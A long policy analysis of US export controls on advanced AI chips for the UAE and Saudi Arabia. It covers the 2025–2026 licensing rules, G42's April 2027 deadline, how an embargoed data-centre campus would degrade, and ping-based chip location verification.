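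Nvidia designs its chips in California, but the Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of them, and a server containing them can travel from Taiwan to Abu Dhabi without entering the United States. American export law still covers the shipment. Under the foreign direct product rule, the US government claims authority over a foreign product if its maker used certain American technology or software, or a factory whose main equipment derives from American technology. TSMC's advanced factories depend on American machines, and chip designers depend on American design software, so practically every advanced AI chip made outside China falls under the rule.

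TSMC complies with US export controls because it could otherwise lose access to American machines, parts and software, which would hurt it far more than losing any one sale. Washington's control over Gulf buyers therefore depends on its leverage over chipmakers, and would weaken if the chipmakers found other suppliers. Oil producers have no comparable leverage over one another, so Saudi Arabia cannot block Norway's oil sales.

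The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export licensing for the Commerce Department, has since extended the rule. In October 2023 it added two Chinese chip developers and their subsidiaries to its Entity List, a register of foreign companies that suppliers need a licence to deal with. Foundries, the factories that make chips to other companies' designs, then needed a BIS licence to send those developers the chips they had designed, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*. In January 2025 BIS extended the rule to more destinations to match the Biden administration's new controls on AI chips, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2025). BIS formally repealed most of those controls in November 2026 but kept the rule's worldwide reach, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule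 Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026).

A Gulf company could not easily escape export controls by designing its own chip, because it would still need a foundry to make it. Foundries must presume that an advanced processor is a controlled data centre chip until they can show otherwise. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) sets out the November 2026 rule, which leaves foundries fewer ways to show this when the designer is in a country that needs licences for AI chips. Saudi Arabia and most buyers in the UAE need these licences, so the change probably affects Gulf designers.

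### The November 2025 approvals

Six months after Trump and Sheikh Mohamed unveiled the Abu Dhabi campus, G42 and Humain received their first large export approvals. The Commerce Department announced in its *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* that each company could buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. The limit applies to computing power, according to Bloomberg's *US Approval for Advanced Chips Boosts UAE, Saudi AI Ambitions* (2025), so either company could presumably buy more chips if they were weaker.

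Business Recorder valued 35,000 such chips at about $1 billion, but that order is a small part of either company's plans. Humain's plan for up to 600,000 Nvidia chips is 17 times as large, though the chips for its American sites need no export licence. G42's allowance would draw roughly 110 MW at about 3 kilowatts a chip, so filling a 5 GW campus would take more than 40 approvals of the same size.

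Small approvals help a government keep its leverage, because it can ask for something each time it grants one. The Commerce Department also attached "rigorous security and reporting requirements", which it did not publish. The Middle East Institute calls this a "vague mandate" and wants the department to make the requirements public. While they stay secret, officials can decide later that a buyer has fallen short, or overlook a breach without anyone outside noticing. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how strict the conditions are.

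### The July 2026 rule

In July 2026 BIS largely gave up approving Emirati purchases one at a time. It moved the UAE into a group of favoured trading partners that includes India, South Korea and several European states, and made it easier to send the country drones, satellites and military equipment. BIS kept the licence requirement for AI chips but exempted a list of approved entities. The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* gives the list in three parts:

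- **UAE government agencies**, including the defence ministry and the armed forces. State-owned companies and government contractors do not qualify.
- **G42 and Core42**, its cloud computing subsidiary.
- **Eight American companies and their subsidiaries:** Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI.

Everyone in the UAE who is not on the approved list still needs a licence. Cisco and SoftBank, two of G42's partners in Stargate UAE, are not on the list. Neither is MGX, the Abu Dhabi investment firm, although BIS said it would look favourably on applications that involve it. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) points out that this promise appears only in the introduction to the rule, so shipments to MGX still need individual review. The final recipient and every end user of a shipment must be on the list, so an approved company cannot buy chips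 for an unapproved one.

Other companies can ask to join. The commerce secretary has 30 days to decide, after consulting the secretary of state and the national security adviser, and is supposed to consider American security interests and the applicant's record of following the rules. Approval leaves some older restrictions in force, including bans on particular users and uses. *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE* (Egan, Leiter and colleagues, 2026) therefore advises exporters to keep checking every customer.

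BIS expects the whole rule to reduce licence applications by only about 50 a year, but one application can cover a billion dollars' worth of chips.

The more important change is what happens if officials do nothing. A company that needs a licence has to wait for it, so Washington can apply pressure by working slowly, whereas a company on the list can keep ordering until officials remove it. Removing a company would be legally easy, because export rules are exempt from the usual period of public comment, and this one took effect as soon as BIS released it. It would be much harder politically, since an administration would have to confront Microsoft publicly to cut off the company's data centres in Abu Dhabi.

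### G42's deadline

G42 and Core42 are the only entities on the list whose approval has an end date. It expires automatically on 6 April 2027, 270 days after the rule took effect. (Egan and colleagues give 10 April, but the rule gives 6 April.) To keep their status, the two must "become U.S. companies" by then or get new approval. BIS has not defined the phrase, as Morgan Lewis notes, so it could accept anything from a new head office to a change of owner.

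G42 seems to be preparing for the more demanding interpretation. According to TNW's *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres*, Bloomberg reported in early September 2026 that G42 executives had held exploratory talks about selling a majority stake to American companies. Another option was to set up a new company in the United States. G42 had then made no final decision, and its spokesperson declined to discuss the talks.

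Microsoft and the American private equity firm Silver Lake already own parts of G42, alongside Mubadala. A majority stake would be a far bigger concession, because it would give foreigners control of the UAE's leading AI company, whose chairman is the president's brother. No Gulf ruler asked for a controlling stake in Exxon as a condition of selling oil to Americans. In the oil trade, ownership passed from American companies to Gulf states.

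TNW argues that American ownership is attractive to G42 because it would turn "a licence into a property right". That seems too strong. American ownership would make G42 more acceptable to the US government, but it wouldn't give G42 a permanent right to chips. G42 would still need a place on the list, since American companies not on it need licences too, and BIS could later remove G42. US courts and regulators could also reach an American parent company more easily.

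If no sale went through and the approval lapsed, G42 would have to apply for licences again, as it did in 2025, and it could not order chips for the later phases with any confidence. But Oracle, OpenAI and Microsoft could still bring chips to the same campus, and G42 could earn money by housing those chips or rent computing from the companies. Emirati ministries could also go on buying chips for their own use. A refusal in April would therefore affect who owns the chips in Abu Dhabi much more than whether chips arrive there. Stopping them would take a separate decision against American companies.

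### Saudi Arabia still needs licences

Saudi Arabia has no list of this kind. BIS groups it with other countries that raise concerns about missile technology, and AI chips bound for any of them need a licence. The UAE left this group in July. The requirement depends on where the chips are going, so it applies to American companies too. xAI can import chips to Abu Dhabi without a licence but would need one for the 500 MW data centre it plans with Humain in Saudi Arabia.

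| Who wants the chips? | For use in the UAE | For use in Saudi Arabia |
|---|---|---|
| Government agencies | No licence needed | Licence needed |
| The main national AI company | G42: no licence needed until 6 April 2027 | Humain: licence needed; approval in November 2025 for the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s |
| The eight named American companies | No licence needed | Licence needed |
| Other companies | Licence needed, unless they join the list | Licence needed |

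This may not slow Humain much for now. Its October 2026 plan with Nvidia, for around 27,000 GPUs, would fit within the 2025 approval if Humain has not already used too much of it. Its target of over 6 GW by 2034 would require many more approvals.

Morgan Lewis expects the Emirati rule to be the template if Washington offers similar terms to other Gulf states. That gives Saudi Arabia terms to work towards and Washington a second negotiation in which to seek concessions. Washington could, for instance, ask Humain to match whatever G42 gives up in April. Oil exporters seldom had this advantage. They could offer one customer a discount or better credit, but a buyer that disliked its terms could buy similar crude elsewhere.

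### Who in Washington would refuse?

The companies that sell chips have the most obvious reason to oppose a refusal to supply the Gulf. At the chip price given by Business Recorder, the reported ceiling of 500,000 chips a year for the UAE would be worth about $14 billion. In Reuters, Freifeld described the July rule as creating revenue opportunities for American technology companies. While demand is high, Nvidia can sell the chips from a refused order to other buyers. If demand fell, it would lose the revenue, so it would probably oppose a refusal most strongly then.

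The White House has its own reasons to approve the supply. It wants Gulf investment and wants the rest of the world to build AI on American technology, and in 2026 it also wanted Emirati help against Iran. Sheikh Tahnoun approached the White House directly after the war began, according to TNW, which cites the Wall Street Journal. In July Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of BIS, told Congress that the administration no longer intended to replace Biden's worldwide controls on AI chips.

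The US administration has even relaxed its policy towards China, the main target of its chip export controls. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* replaced the presumption that licences for Nvidia's H200 and weaker chips would be denied with case-by-case review. The H200 is a generation behind the GB300, so this did not put China on the same footing as the UAE. Still, an administration willing to consider selling AI chips to China would find it awkward to refuse them to a military partner.

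Members of Congress have been more sceptical. At a hearing in February 2026, Democrats raised the sale of 49 per cent of World Liberty Financial, a Trump family cryptocurrency venture, to a company linked to Sheikh Tahnoun. The sale took place shortly before Trump returned to office and months before the chip approvals. Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state for economic affairs, rejected the suggestion that the sale had led to the approvals. He said this wrongly assumed that the UAE could not otherwise have obtained the technology, since the United States wants to export AI chips. The order of events does not prove a connection, and TNW reports that no investigation has found improper conduct.

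Helberg's answer matters for leverage as well as ethics. If the United States wants to export the chips anyway, Emirati officials have less reason to fear that it will withhold them. But if private business influenced the approvals, they would be poor evidence of what the United States as a country needs from the UAE. Neither case supports reading each approval as the result of careful bargaining between two states.

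Congress has little direct say over individual chip shipments. An administration must by law notify Congress before a large arms sale, which gives opponents time to object, but the July rule took effect without a vote. Legislators can hold hearings and pass laws, and some have backed a Chip Security Act that would make exporters check where their chips end up. Morrison Foerster reported in November that observers expected Congress to closely oversee the administration's approach to chips reaching China.

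### The November 2026 rule on rented computing

Just as traders rerouted crude to get round the 1973 embargo, companies that cannot buy AI chips have rented the use of chips in countries that can buy them. This was legal for years. BIS concluded in 2009 that selling computing power over a network was not an export, and confirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

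Critics of the July rule feared that the UAE would become such a place. They worried that computing power in G42's data centres could end up rented to Beijing, as Mattone (2026) reported in *Trump sblocca i chip per gli Emirati, nonostante il rischio cinese* in the Italian newspaper Il Foglio. Requiring every end user to be on the list gives only partial protection, because a customer that rents computing power never receives a chip.

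BIS closed much of this gap with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know that it will provide a significant amount of computing to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China or another country under an American arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits it handles in each operation. An H100 scores nearly 16,000, so the threshold equals about 760 H100s. Linked data centres count as one, so an operator cannot avoid the threshold by splitting a large Chinese customer's computing among several buildings.

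The licence requirement continues after delivery. If a data centre bought its chips for local customers and later began providing that much computing to a Chinese company, its owner or operator would need a licence for the change. Data centres that already had such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get one or "face future export restrictions". This is stricter than guidance from the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) six months earlier, at the end of May, which assured operators who followed the rules in good faith that they need not stop using chips they already had. Recommender systems, such as those that choose posts on social media, are exempt from the new rule.

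BIS also introduced licence requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because it thought chips sent there were too likely to be diverted. The rule also affects the Gulf. The July approvals did not exempt anyone from BIS's restrictions on particular uses, which include the control on rented computing. G42 would therefore need a licence to serve a large Chinese customer from Abu Dhabi, and it seems Microsoft would too. For Saudi Arabia, the rule gives the existing licence requirement a firmer legal basis. For the previous 18 months, BIS had relied on announcements about which parts of the old rules it would enforce.

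The Bureau of Industry and Security also threatened countries that tolerate evasion with new licence requirements, import restrictions or a lower status under American export rules. The UAE has more to lose than it would have had a year earlier, since it gained its favourable status only in July. An early concession can therefore add to Washington's leverage by giving it something it can threaten to take away.

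The rule's origin suggests that Washington is divided. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. (Under a Trump executive order, BIS now calls AI "super intelligence".) Agencies rarely credit other departments with their own rules. Officials at the Commerce Department, which oversees BIS, may have disagreed with this one or wanted others to answer for it. A Gulf government that has won over Commerce therefore cannot assume it has the support of the rest of the administration.

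The rule's timing may owe something to events at Nvidia. Jensen Huang, its chief executive since 1993, resigned on 12 November after press reports about his private life, including a relationship that raised national security concerns. Grantham-Philips (2026), in *What we know after Jensen Huang resigns as Nvidia's CEO*, writes that he had often been at Trump's side in Washington. CBS News' *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access* (2026) reported that his exit had heightened concern about Chinese companies renting Nvidia chips in South-East Asia. But Wiley calls the rule "long-awaited", so the scandal probably did more to hasten it than to cause it.

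Nvidia has since set up a board committee on export controls, to which its existing compliance team will report (Bonifacic, 2026, *NVIDIA Establishes Export Control Committee Following Jensen Huang Resignation*). For now, the company is likely to be more cautious about doubtful customers and less effective at lobbying for looser rules. That could change quickly, since Trump said a push to bring Huang back "isn't a bad idea" (Combs, 2026, *After Jensen Huang's resignation, US Commerce finalises AI export rule*).

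### Weak leverage, or leverage already spent?

Outside observers can't easily tell why a government has loosened chip licensing. It may have obtained what it wanted in return, or its threat to withhold chips may never have been believable, perhaps because carrying it out would have hurt its own companies or upset an ally it needed.

G42 broke with China and then got money from Microsoft and a path to American chips, which fits the idea of an exchange. Helberg told Congress that by February 2026 the company had agreed to let American officials monitor who was using its chips. The UAE helped the United States in the war with Iran, and the July rule cites that help as a reason for better treatment. TNW observes that each of G42's concessions has earned it only temporary permission. If that is right, Washington has kept the power to withdraw its consent.

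The terms for American companies look more like a gift. Eight of them can now import chips into the UAE with no end date, and it is hard to identify anything the UAE did in July in return. It had made its main investment pledge 16 months earlier. Just Security's complaint that Washington "handed away" its control applies much better to these companies than to G42. American companies were always going to own most of the computing in the UAE, so Washington has given up routine approval over the larger part of the campus and kept a deadline for the smaller part. The administration could reply that American-owned chips are less of a risk and need less control.

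The outcome in April 2027 should show how much G42 fears a refusal. If it sells a majority stake to Americans to keep its access, the threat was strong enough to win control of another country's leading AI company, which is more than any oil embargo achieved. If BIS extends the approval and G42 stays Emirati-owned, other Gulf buyers will conclude that American deadlines are negotiable. BIS has never defined a "U.S. company", so it could also accept a new American holding company with the same Emirati owners as compliance.

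## How long a campus lasts without new chips, parts and software

If G42's approval lapsed and the Commerce Department then refused it licences, the chips already in Abu Dhabi would keep working. An oil importer that was cut off could last only until its stored oil ran out. A chip embargo therefore takes effect more slowly than an oil embargo, and how slowly depends on how the chips age.

Ageing can mean that a chip breaks, that it still works but costs too much to run compared with newer chips, or that its owner has finished writing off its cost in the accounts. A buyer that Washington had cut off would worry mainly about breakage, because obsolescence and accounting matter most to owners who can buy replacements.

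### How often chips break

Faults are routine in large clusters. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026), a paper on failures in AI data centres, cites a figure of 56.6 hours between failures, at best, for a cluster of 3,000 GPUs. That is about 155 failures a year, or one for every 19 GPUs. Meta trained its OPT-175B language model on 992 A100s, the generation before the H100, and had to restart more than 105 times, or about once every 14 hours. Many failures do no lasting damage, however, and a software error or a bad cable can force a restart just as a broken chip can.

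Meta published a fuller list of causes for a later model, Llama 3, which it trained on 16,384 H100s. In its 2024 paper, Meta reported 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days and attributed 220 of them to faulty GPUs or their memory. At that rate, about 9 per cent of the GPUs would develop a fault in a year. Technicians can get some of these working again, so a permanent loss of 10 per cent a year is a fairly pessimistic estimate, at least while the chips are new.

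*Story of Two GPUs* (2025) covers two and a half years of GPU errors on Delta, a supercomputer at the University of Illinois. The most fragile component was the GPU System Processor, a small processor inside the GPU that runs part of Nvidia's control software. The paper estimates that larger systems would need 5 to 20 per cent more GPUs than their work requires, to cover for those out of service.

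A campus that started with 100,000 chips and lost 10 per cent a year would have about 67,000 working chips after four years and about 50,000 after seven. Losses would probably speed up as the chips wore out. Many H100s and A100s in China have run without a break for years, and The Decoder reports that they now fail at high rates. At a loss of 20 per cent a year, half the chips would be gone in three and a half years.

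### When newer chips make old ones look expensive

Nvidia has followed the H100's generation, Hopper, with Blackwell, and a third generation, Rubin, is arriving. *InferenceX v2* (Patel, Quilici and Shan, 2026) compares the speed and cost of running AI models on several generations of chips. According to SemiWiki's summary, racks of Blackwell chips produce 9.7 to 65 times as much text per dollar as Hopper chips, depending on how quickly each user needs an answer. Mujtaba's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper* reports a twentyfold gain in a test of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks in many steps.

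The gap in rental prices is much smaller. In early September 2026 an H100 cost $3.28 an hour and a B200, a Blackwell chip, cost $6.75, according to the Korean journalist 정 (2026) in *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑*. The newer chip therefore rented for about twice as much as the older one, not ten or sixty times as much. The largest gains come from using whole racks of linked chips to serve very large models, the work Blackwell suits best. H100s can still be the best value for training, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*.

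The usual reason to scrap a working chip is that a newer one would make better use of the electricity. IT-Online says Nvidia's GB300 systems produce up to 50 times as much output per megawatt as Hopper, and Nvidia promises up to ten times more again from Rubin for some kinds of model. Even if typical gains are far smaller, a campus with a fixed power supply gives up a lot of output by keeping its Hopper chips when it could get new ones. An operator cut off from new chips loses nothing by keeping its old ones, because it cannot replace them.

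Such an operator would run a chip until it broke, or until its output was worth less than the cost of running it. An H100 draws 700 watts, or perhaps twice that with its share of the server and cooling. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, its electricity would then cost about 14 cents an hour. The rent could fall by 95 per cent from its September level and still cover that. Staff and maintenance would raise the break-even rent, while cheap Gulf power would lower it.

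The rent has in fact swung a long way in both directions:

- H100 prices fell by 64 per cent before the current shortage, according to Introl's *GPU Cloud Prices Collapse*.
- They then rose by nearly 60 per cent in the year to November 2026, as the Chinese-language newspaper report 星島日報's *英偉達股價腰斬 舊款芯片租金反升六成* (2026) found, even though Nvidia's share price had almost halved since October.
- By late November sellers had unsold servers and rents were falling, according to The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates*.
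- Yet EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) has the H100, H200 and B200 all rising in the week to 28 November.

The sources also differ on the price level. In mid-October, H100s were renting for $2.74 an hour, while the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). If the transaction price fell by another 64 per cent, it would still be about $1, or seven times the cost of the electricity.

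Scarcity explains most of the rebound. 정 reports that companies that could not get enough Blackwell and Rubin chips turned to H100s. Some analysts quoted in 星島日報 blame tighter credit, presumably because companies that can't borrow to buy chips have to rent them. Scarcity adds to the leverage of refusing a licence by making the refusal harder to get round, but it also reduces that leverage by making the chips a buyer already has more valuable.

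### What the accounts show

Depreciation spreads the cost of a chip over the years its owner expects to use it. According to their annual reports, Microsoft and Alphabet extended the assumed life of their servers from four years to six in 2022 and 2023, and Meta chose five and a half years from January 2025. That same month, Amazon shortened the assumed life of some of its servers from six years to five because AI technology was changing so quickly. Later in 2025, the investor Michael Burry argued that large technology companies were using periods that were too long, which inflated their profits.

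So far H100 rents have not supported Burry's argument. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the AI industry, estimates that a new H100 costs $25,000, or $5,000 a year when spread over five years. Four years after the chip's launch, an H100 rented out all year at October's transaction price would bring in about $24,000, from which the owner would also have to pay for servers, buildings and staff.

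A chip can keep running after its book value reaches zero. Depreciation schedules are therefore better evidence of when a company plans to buy new chips, and so how often it will need Washington's permission, than of when its old ones will stop working. Benaim, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy expect a buyer to need new chips every few years. That interval is reasonable for a company that wants to stay competitive, but probably too short for one that only wants to keep its computers running.

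### What the supplier still provides

Owners in China already have Nvidia chips repaired without Nvidia's help. The US government banned H100 sales to China in September 2022, before the chip's launch, but smugglers brought many in. About a dozen small companies now repair them, according to BNN Bloomberg's *In China, repair demand for banned Nvidia AI chipsets booms* (2025), a Reuters report. The Decoder reports that one company handles up to 500 chips a month and tests them in a room of 256 servers that simulates a data centre. Another repairs as many as 200 a month and charges about a tenth of a chip's original price.

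At a failure rate of 10 per cent a year, the 35,000 chips that G42 had permission to buy in November 2025 would produce about 290 faulty ones a month. One of the larger repair workshops could handle that many. An Nvidia spokesperson told Reuters that using the chips without official support makes no technical or economic sense, but Chinese owners evidently disagree, since they pay for repairs.

Repairs would be harder in Abu Dhabi than in Shenzhen, where workshops have one of the world's largest concentrations of electronics suppliers and technicians nearby and can strip broken smuggled chips for parts. GB300s also come in liquid-cooled racks of 72 linked GPUs, so a leak or a failed connection can put many chips out of action at once. The operator would need replacement pumps, cables, power supplies and network switches as well as GPUs. It could buy some of these outside the United States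 and dismantle some racks to keep others running.

Owners of American weapons have kept them working without American support for decades. Iran bought 79 F-14 fighters before the 1979 revolution ended that support. It kept some of them flying for about forty years by taking parts from the others, making some itself and buying more on the black market. By then several of its neighbours had far newer aircraft.

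Software needs less upkeep than hardware, because a version that works today will usually keep working. The computer's operating system controls the GPU through a driver. Nvidia offers its ordinary drivers as public downloads, so an embargoed operator could probably get new ones through somebody else. Nvidia has also published the source code for part of its Linux driver. But the firmware, the code inside the GPU itself, is closed and runs only with Nvidia's digital signature, so the operator could not write its own fixes. The GPU System Processor, the part that caused the most trouble on Delta, depends on that firmware.

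Nvidia also eventually drops old chips from new versions of its software. The 2025 version of CUDA, its programming toolkit, ended support for the Volta generation eight years after its 2017 launch. Most companies depreciate their chips over a shorter period than that. An operator could stay on an old version of CUDA, but would have more and more trouble running new AI models on it.

Security is a more urgent problem. When a company fixes a flaw in its software, attackers can study the fix to find the flaw and then attack anyone who has not installed it. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a test in which GLM 5.3, an AI model that anyone can download, did this to the Firefox browser without human help for about $1,000 per version. Firefox users are exposed only until the fix reaches them, but an operator that could not get new firmware would be exposed for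 as long as the embargo lasted. The machines most at risk would be those that strangers can reach over the internet, and the operator might have to disconnect some of its systems or stop renting them to outside customers.

Licences are a smaller obstacle. Nvidia charges yearly fees for some business software, and its program for sharing one GPU among several virtual machines slows down if it can't find a valid licence. Much of the software for training and running models, such as PyTorch and vLLM, is free and open-source.

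Skilled staff would be harder to replace. American companies are due to run most of the computing in the UAE, and if they left, they would take their engineers and private models with them. G42 could hire some of the engineers or train its own, but it would have to learn during the embargo how to run the largest machines. It would be much better placed if it had already run them itself, so the UAE has a reason to want operating experience as well as rent from the American companies on its campus.

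### What two years without deliveries would do

Suppose that a campus has capacity K on the day deliveries stop, and that a share d of its chips fails each year. After t years its capacity is

K·e^(−dt)

where e is about 2.718. This assumes that the owner finds no replacements, Chinese or smuggled, and that nobody can switch the chips off from outside, which would make the cut-off immediate.

At a failure rate of 10 per cent (d = 0.10), the campus would still have 82 per cent of its capacity after two years. Its rivals would have kept buying, and if their capacity doubled every year, they would have four times as much as before. The campus's capacity relative to theirs would have fallen to about 20 per cent of its starting level (82 per cent divided by four).

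Repairs would hardly improve that second figure, because almost all of the decline comes from rivals' growth. Even if no chips failed, the campus would fall to 25 per cent of its original standing.

Doubling each year is slow by the industry's recent standards. Li calculates in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that worldwide computing capacity grew 2.6 times in one year. Epoch AI finds that the size of the largest single AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown about 3.3 times a year, and that OpenAI's computing power has grown about fourfold a year.

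Some competitors grow more slowly. The capacity of Saudi Arabia's data centres, measured in megawatts, grew about 1.5 times a year between 2021 and early 2026. Computing power grew faster than that, because newer chips do more with the same electricity, but the rate is plausible for a slow rival to an Emirati campus. All the results below use a failure rate of 10 per cent.

| | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
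|---|---|---|---|
| Share of its own capacity that the campus keeps | 90% | 82% | 74% |
| Standing against a rival growing 1.5 times a year (Saudi data centres) | 60% | 36% | 22% |
| Against a rival growing 2 times a year | 45% | 20% | 9% |
| Against one growing 2.6 times a year (the world's AI computing) | 35% | 12% | 4% |
| Against one growing 3.3 times a year (the largest data centre) | 27% | 8% | 2% |
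| Against one growing 4 times a year (OpenAI) | 23% | 5% | 1% |

These figures may overstate how well the campus would keep up. Estimates of growth usually count how many calculations chips can perform. Li (2026), in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, argues that memory and the links between chips also matter a great deal when a finished model is answering users, and both have improved quickly. By this measure, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year. If that rate continued, a cut-off campus would have about 4 per cent of its original share of world capacity after two years.

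An oil importer can estimate its safety by dividing its stocks by its daily net imports, which gives its days of cover. The International Energy Agency requires members that are net importers to hold at least 90 days' worth. A country that imports 2 million barrels a day and stores 180 million barrels meets the rule exactly, and would run out after 90 days if all imports stopped and it kept using oil at the normal rate. The chip campus would lose about 2 per cent of its capacity in that time. Real oil embargoes are less complete, as the Netherlands and the United States found in 1973, and governments can ration what they have. Even so, oil shortages become painful within weeks or months, while chip failures take years to have that effect.

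A campus could also have days of cover if it bought spares in advance. If it lost 10 per cent of its chips a year, a reserve equal to 20 per cent would replace every failure for two years. That is far longer than an oil reserve lasts, but chips are a worse investment to store. Oil will be just as useful after ten years in storage, while an unused chip earns nothing and falls further behind each new generation. A Gulf buyer with permission for only 35,000 chips would want to use them all.

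### Better algorithms run on old chips too

What a campus can do depends on more than its capacity, because developers keep finding ways to get more from the same chip. Roodman and Bye (2026) calculate in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* that the cost of reaching a given score on a benchmark, a standard test of AI models, has fallen about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, a score of 75 per cent on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents.

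A cut-off campus would not get all of this saving, because some of it comes from newer chips, and AI companies may have cut their profit margins or sold at a loss to win customers. But the cost has fallen six times as fast as the cost of computing, so hardware explains only a small part of the change. Much of the rest comes from better models and better ways of running them, which an owner can install on existing machines.

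Estimates of the pace vary widely. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites a study by Erol and colleagues in which costs fell by a factor of 24.5 a year on one set of mathematics problems but only 3.2 on another. If better algorithms tripled the amount of work of a given quality that an old chip could do every year, each chip would do nine times as much after two years. With 82 per cent of its chips left, the campus could then do more than seven times as much as on the day deliveries stopped.

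The campus would be far more capable than before, but its rivals would be using the same algorithms. Its capacity relative to rivals that doubled theirs each year would still be only 20 per cent of what it was at the start. No oil importer has ever been in that position, because cars' fuel efficiency has never improved fast enough to make a shrinking reserve go seven times as far in two years.

The recent rise in H100 rents fits this account. If newer hardware had produced most of the fall in AI costs, customers should have abandoned older chips, and H100 rents should have fallen along with the price of reaching a given benchmark score. Scarcity explains much of the rise, but better models also made an hour on an H100 more useful than it was two years earlier.

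A cut-off operator could get many of these models without permission, because developers of open-weight models publish them for others to download and run. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) put the best open-weight models about four months behind the best closed models, which developers keep on their own servers. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough to run on a single consumer graphics card matched frontier models within about a year.

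Ornn's *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference* argues that demand for open-weight models keeps older GPUs useful for longer. Ornn, which sells data on chip rents, compared 19 models and found that the cheapest suitable open-weight model completes a task for about a fifth of the price of a comparable closed one. An operator that fully used its rented chips could produce a million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) for 12 to 35 cents.

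However, new models do not always suit old chips. Blackwell can calculate with 4-bit numbers, which saves memory and time, but Hopper has no hardware for this. Models designed for Blackwell will run more slowly on Hopper, and the largest may be impractical to run there. The campus's relative standing could then fall faster than the table indicates, though its absolute ability would probably still rise.

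### Which buyers an embargo would hurt

An Emirati ministry that uses AI to translate documents or answer citizens' questions needs only a certain standard of service, so it might not notice an embargo for several years if it kept its systems secure. It would eventually run short of computing power if it wanted to serve many more people or adopt much more demanding tools. Epoch AI expects demand for agents in particular to outgrow the supply of computing, and a campus with a fixed number of chips could expand its capacity only through better software.

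Within a year, the same embargo would seriously harm a company that wants to train some of the world's best models. G42 would also struggle to sell computing abroad. A customer in Nairobi would compare G42's prices with those of data centres that had newer chips, and would use G42's old machines only while computing was scarce. The embargo would therefore hurt G42 more once the rest of the world had plenty of chips.

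This complicates the forecast that American leverage would fall after a large delivery and recover as the chips aged. If rivals double their capacity every year, a cut-off campus's capacity relative to theirs falls by half in less than 11 months. Washington would therefore recover its leverage over an ambitious AI company almost at once, but it might have to wait most of a decade to recover it over a ministry that only wanted to keep its services running.

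In December 2026 the UAE has little of this protection, because only 200 MW of the 5 GW campus has been built. If deliveries stopped now, it would have at most a twenty-fifth of the computing power it planned. If they stopped after the whole campus was running, it would still have about 3.4 GW four years later. The UAE's best defence against an embargo is therefore to import as many chips as it can while the United States allows it, even though the chips will soon be out of date.

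## Whether chips abroad can be tracked or switched off

Importing chips early protects the UAE only if nobody outside the country can stop them from working. Oil exporters can't disable oil they have already sold. Gulf producers often forbid buyers to resell their crude, but they can punish a breach only by withholding later cargoes. Once a refinery has mixed the crude with other oil and made petrol from it, the producer can't tell where it went.

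Sellers of some machines keep much more control. In 2022, Russian soldiers took 27 farm machines worth nearly $5 million from a John Deere dealer in Melitopol, Ukraine. CNN reported that the dealer's staff followed some of them by GPS to Chechnya, more than 1,100 km away, where the thieves found that the machines had been locked remotely.

The United States has some power to track AI chips in the Gulf, to stop them from running, and to find out what their owners use them for. These are separate powers, but they come mostly from the companies that own, supply or run the chips. Little of that power comes from anything built into the chips.

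### Where a chip is

American officials want to track chips mainly to catch smugglers. Tavenner's *Should We Track AI Chips?* cites an estimate that more than 450,000 advanced chips reached China illegally in 2024 and 2025, about 13 times the number the Commerce Department let G42 buy in November 2025. A chip often passes through a server maker, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches a user, and any of them can divert it.

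The leading proposal for finding a chip from a distance is ping-based location verification. A server at a known place sends the chip a message, and the chip answers with a digital signature that proves its identity. The server times the exchange. Because the signal has to travel there and back,

distance ≤ signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200,000 km a second, so if a chip answers a server's request in 10 milliseconds, it is at most 1,000 km from that server. It is probably much closer, because cables seldom run straight and equipment takes time to respond. Officials learn only that they "can rule out that the chip is further away", as the researcher Erich Grunewald puts it in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. Using servers in several places narrows the area, since the chip must be within the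 maximum distance from each one.

The nearest Chinese territory is about 2,400 km from Abu Dhabi, so a chip that answered a server in Abu Dhabi in less than 24 milliseconds could not be in China. A chip in Abu Dhabi should pass this test easily. A data centre in Hanoi, less than 200 km from the Chinese border, would need a much more precise measurement.

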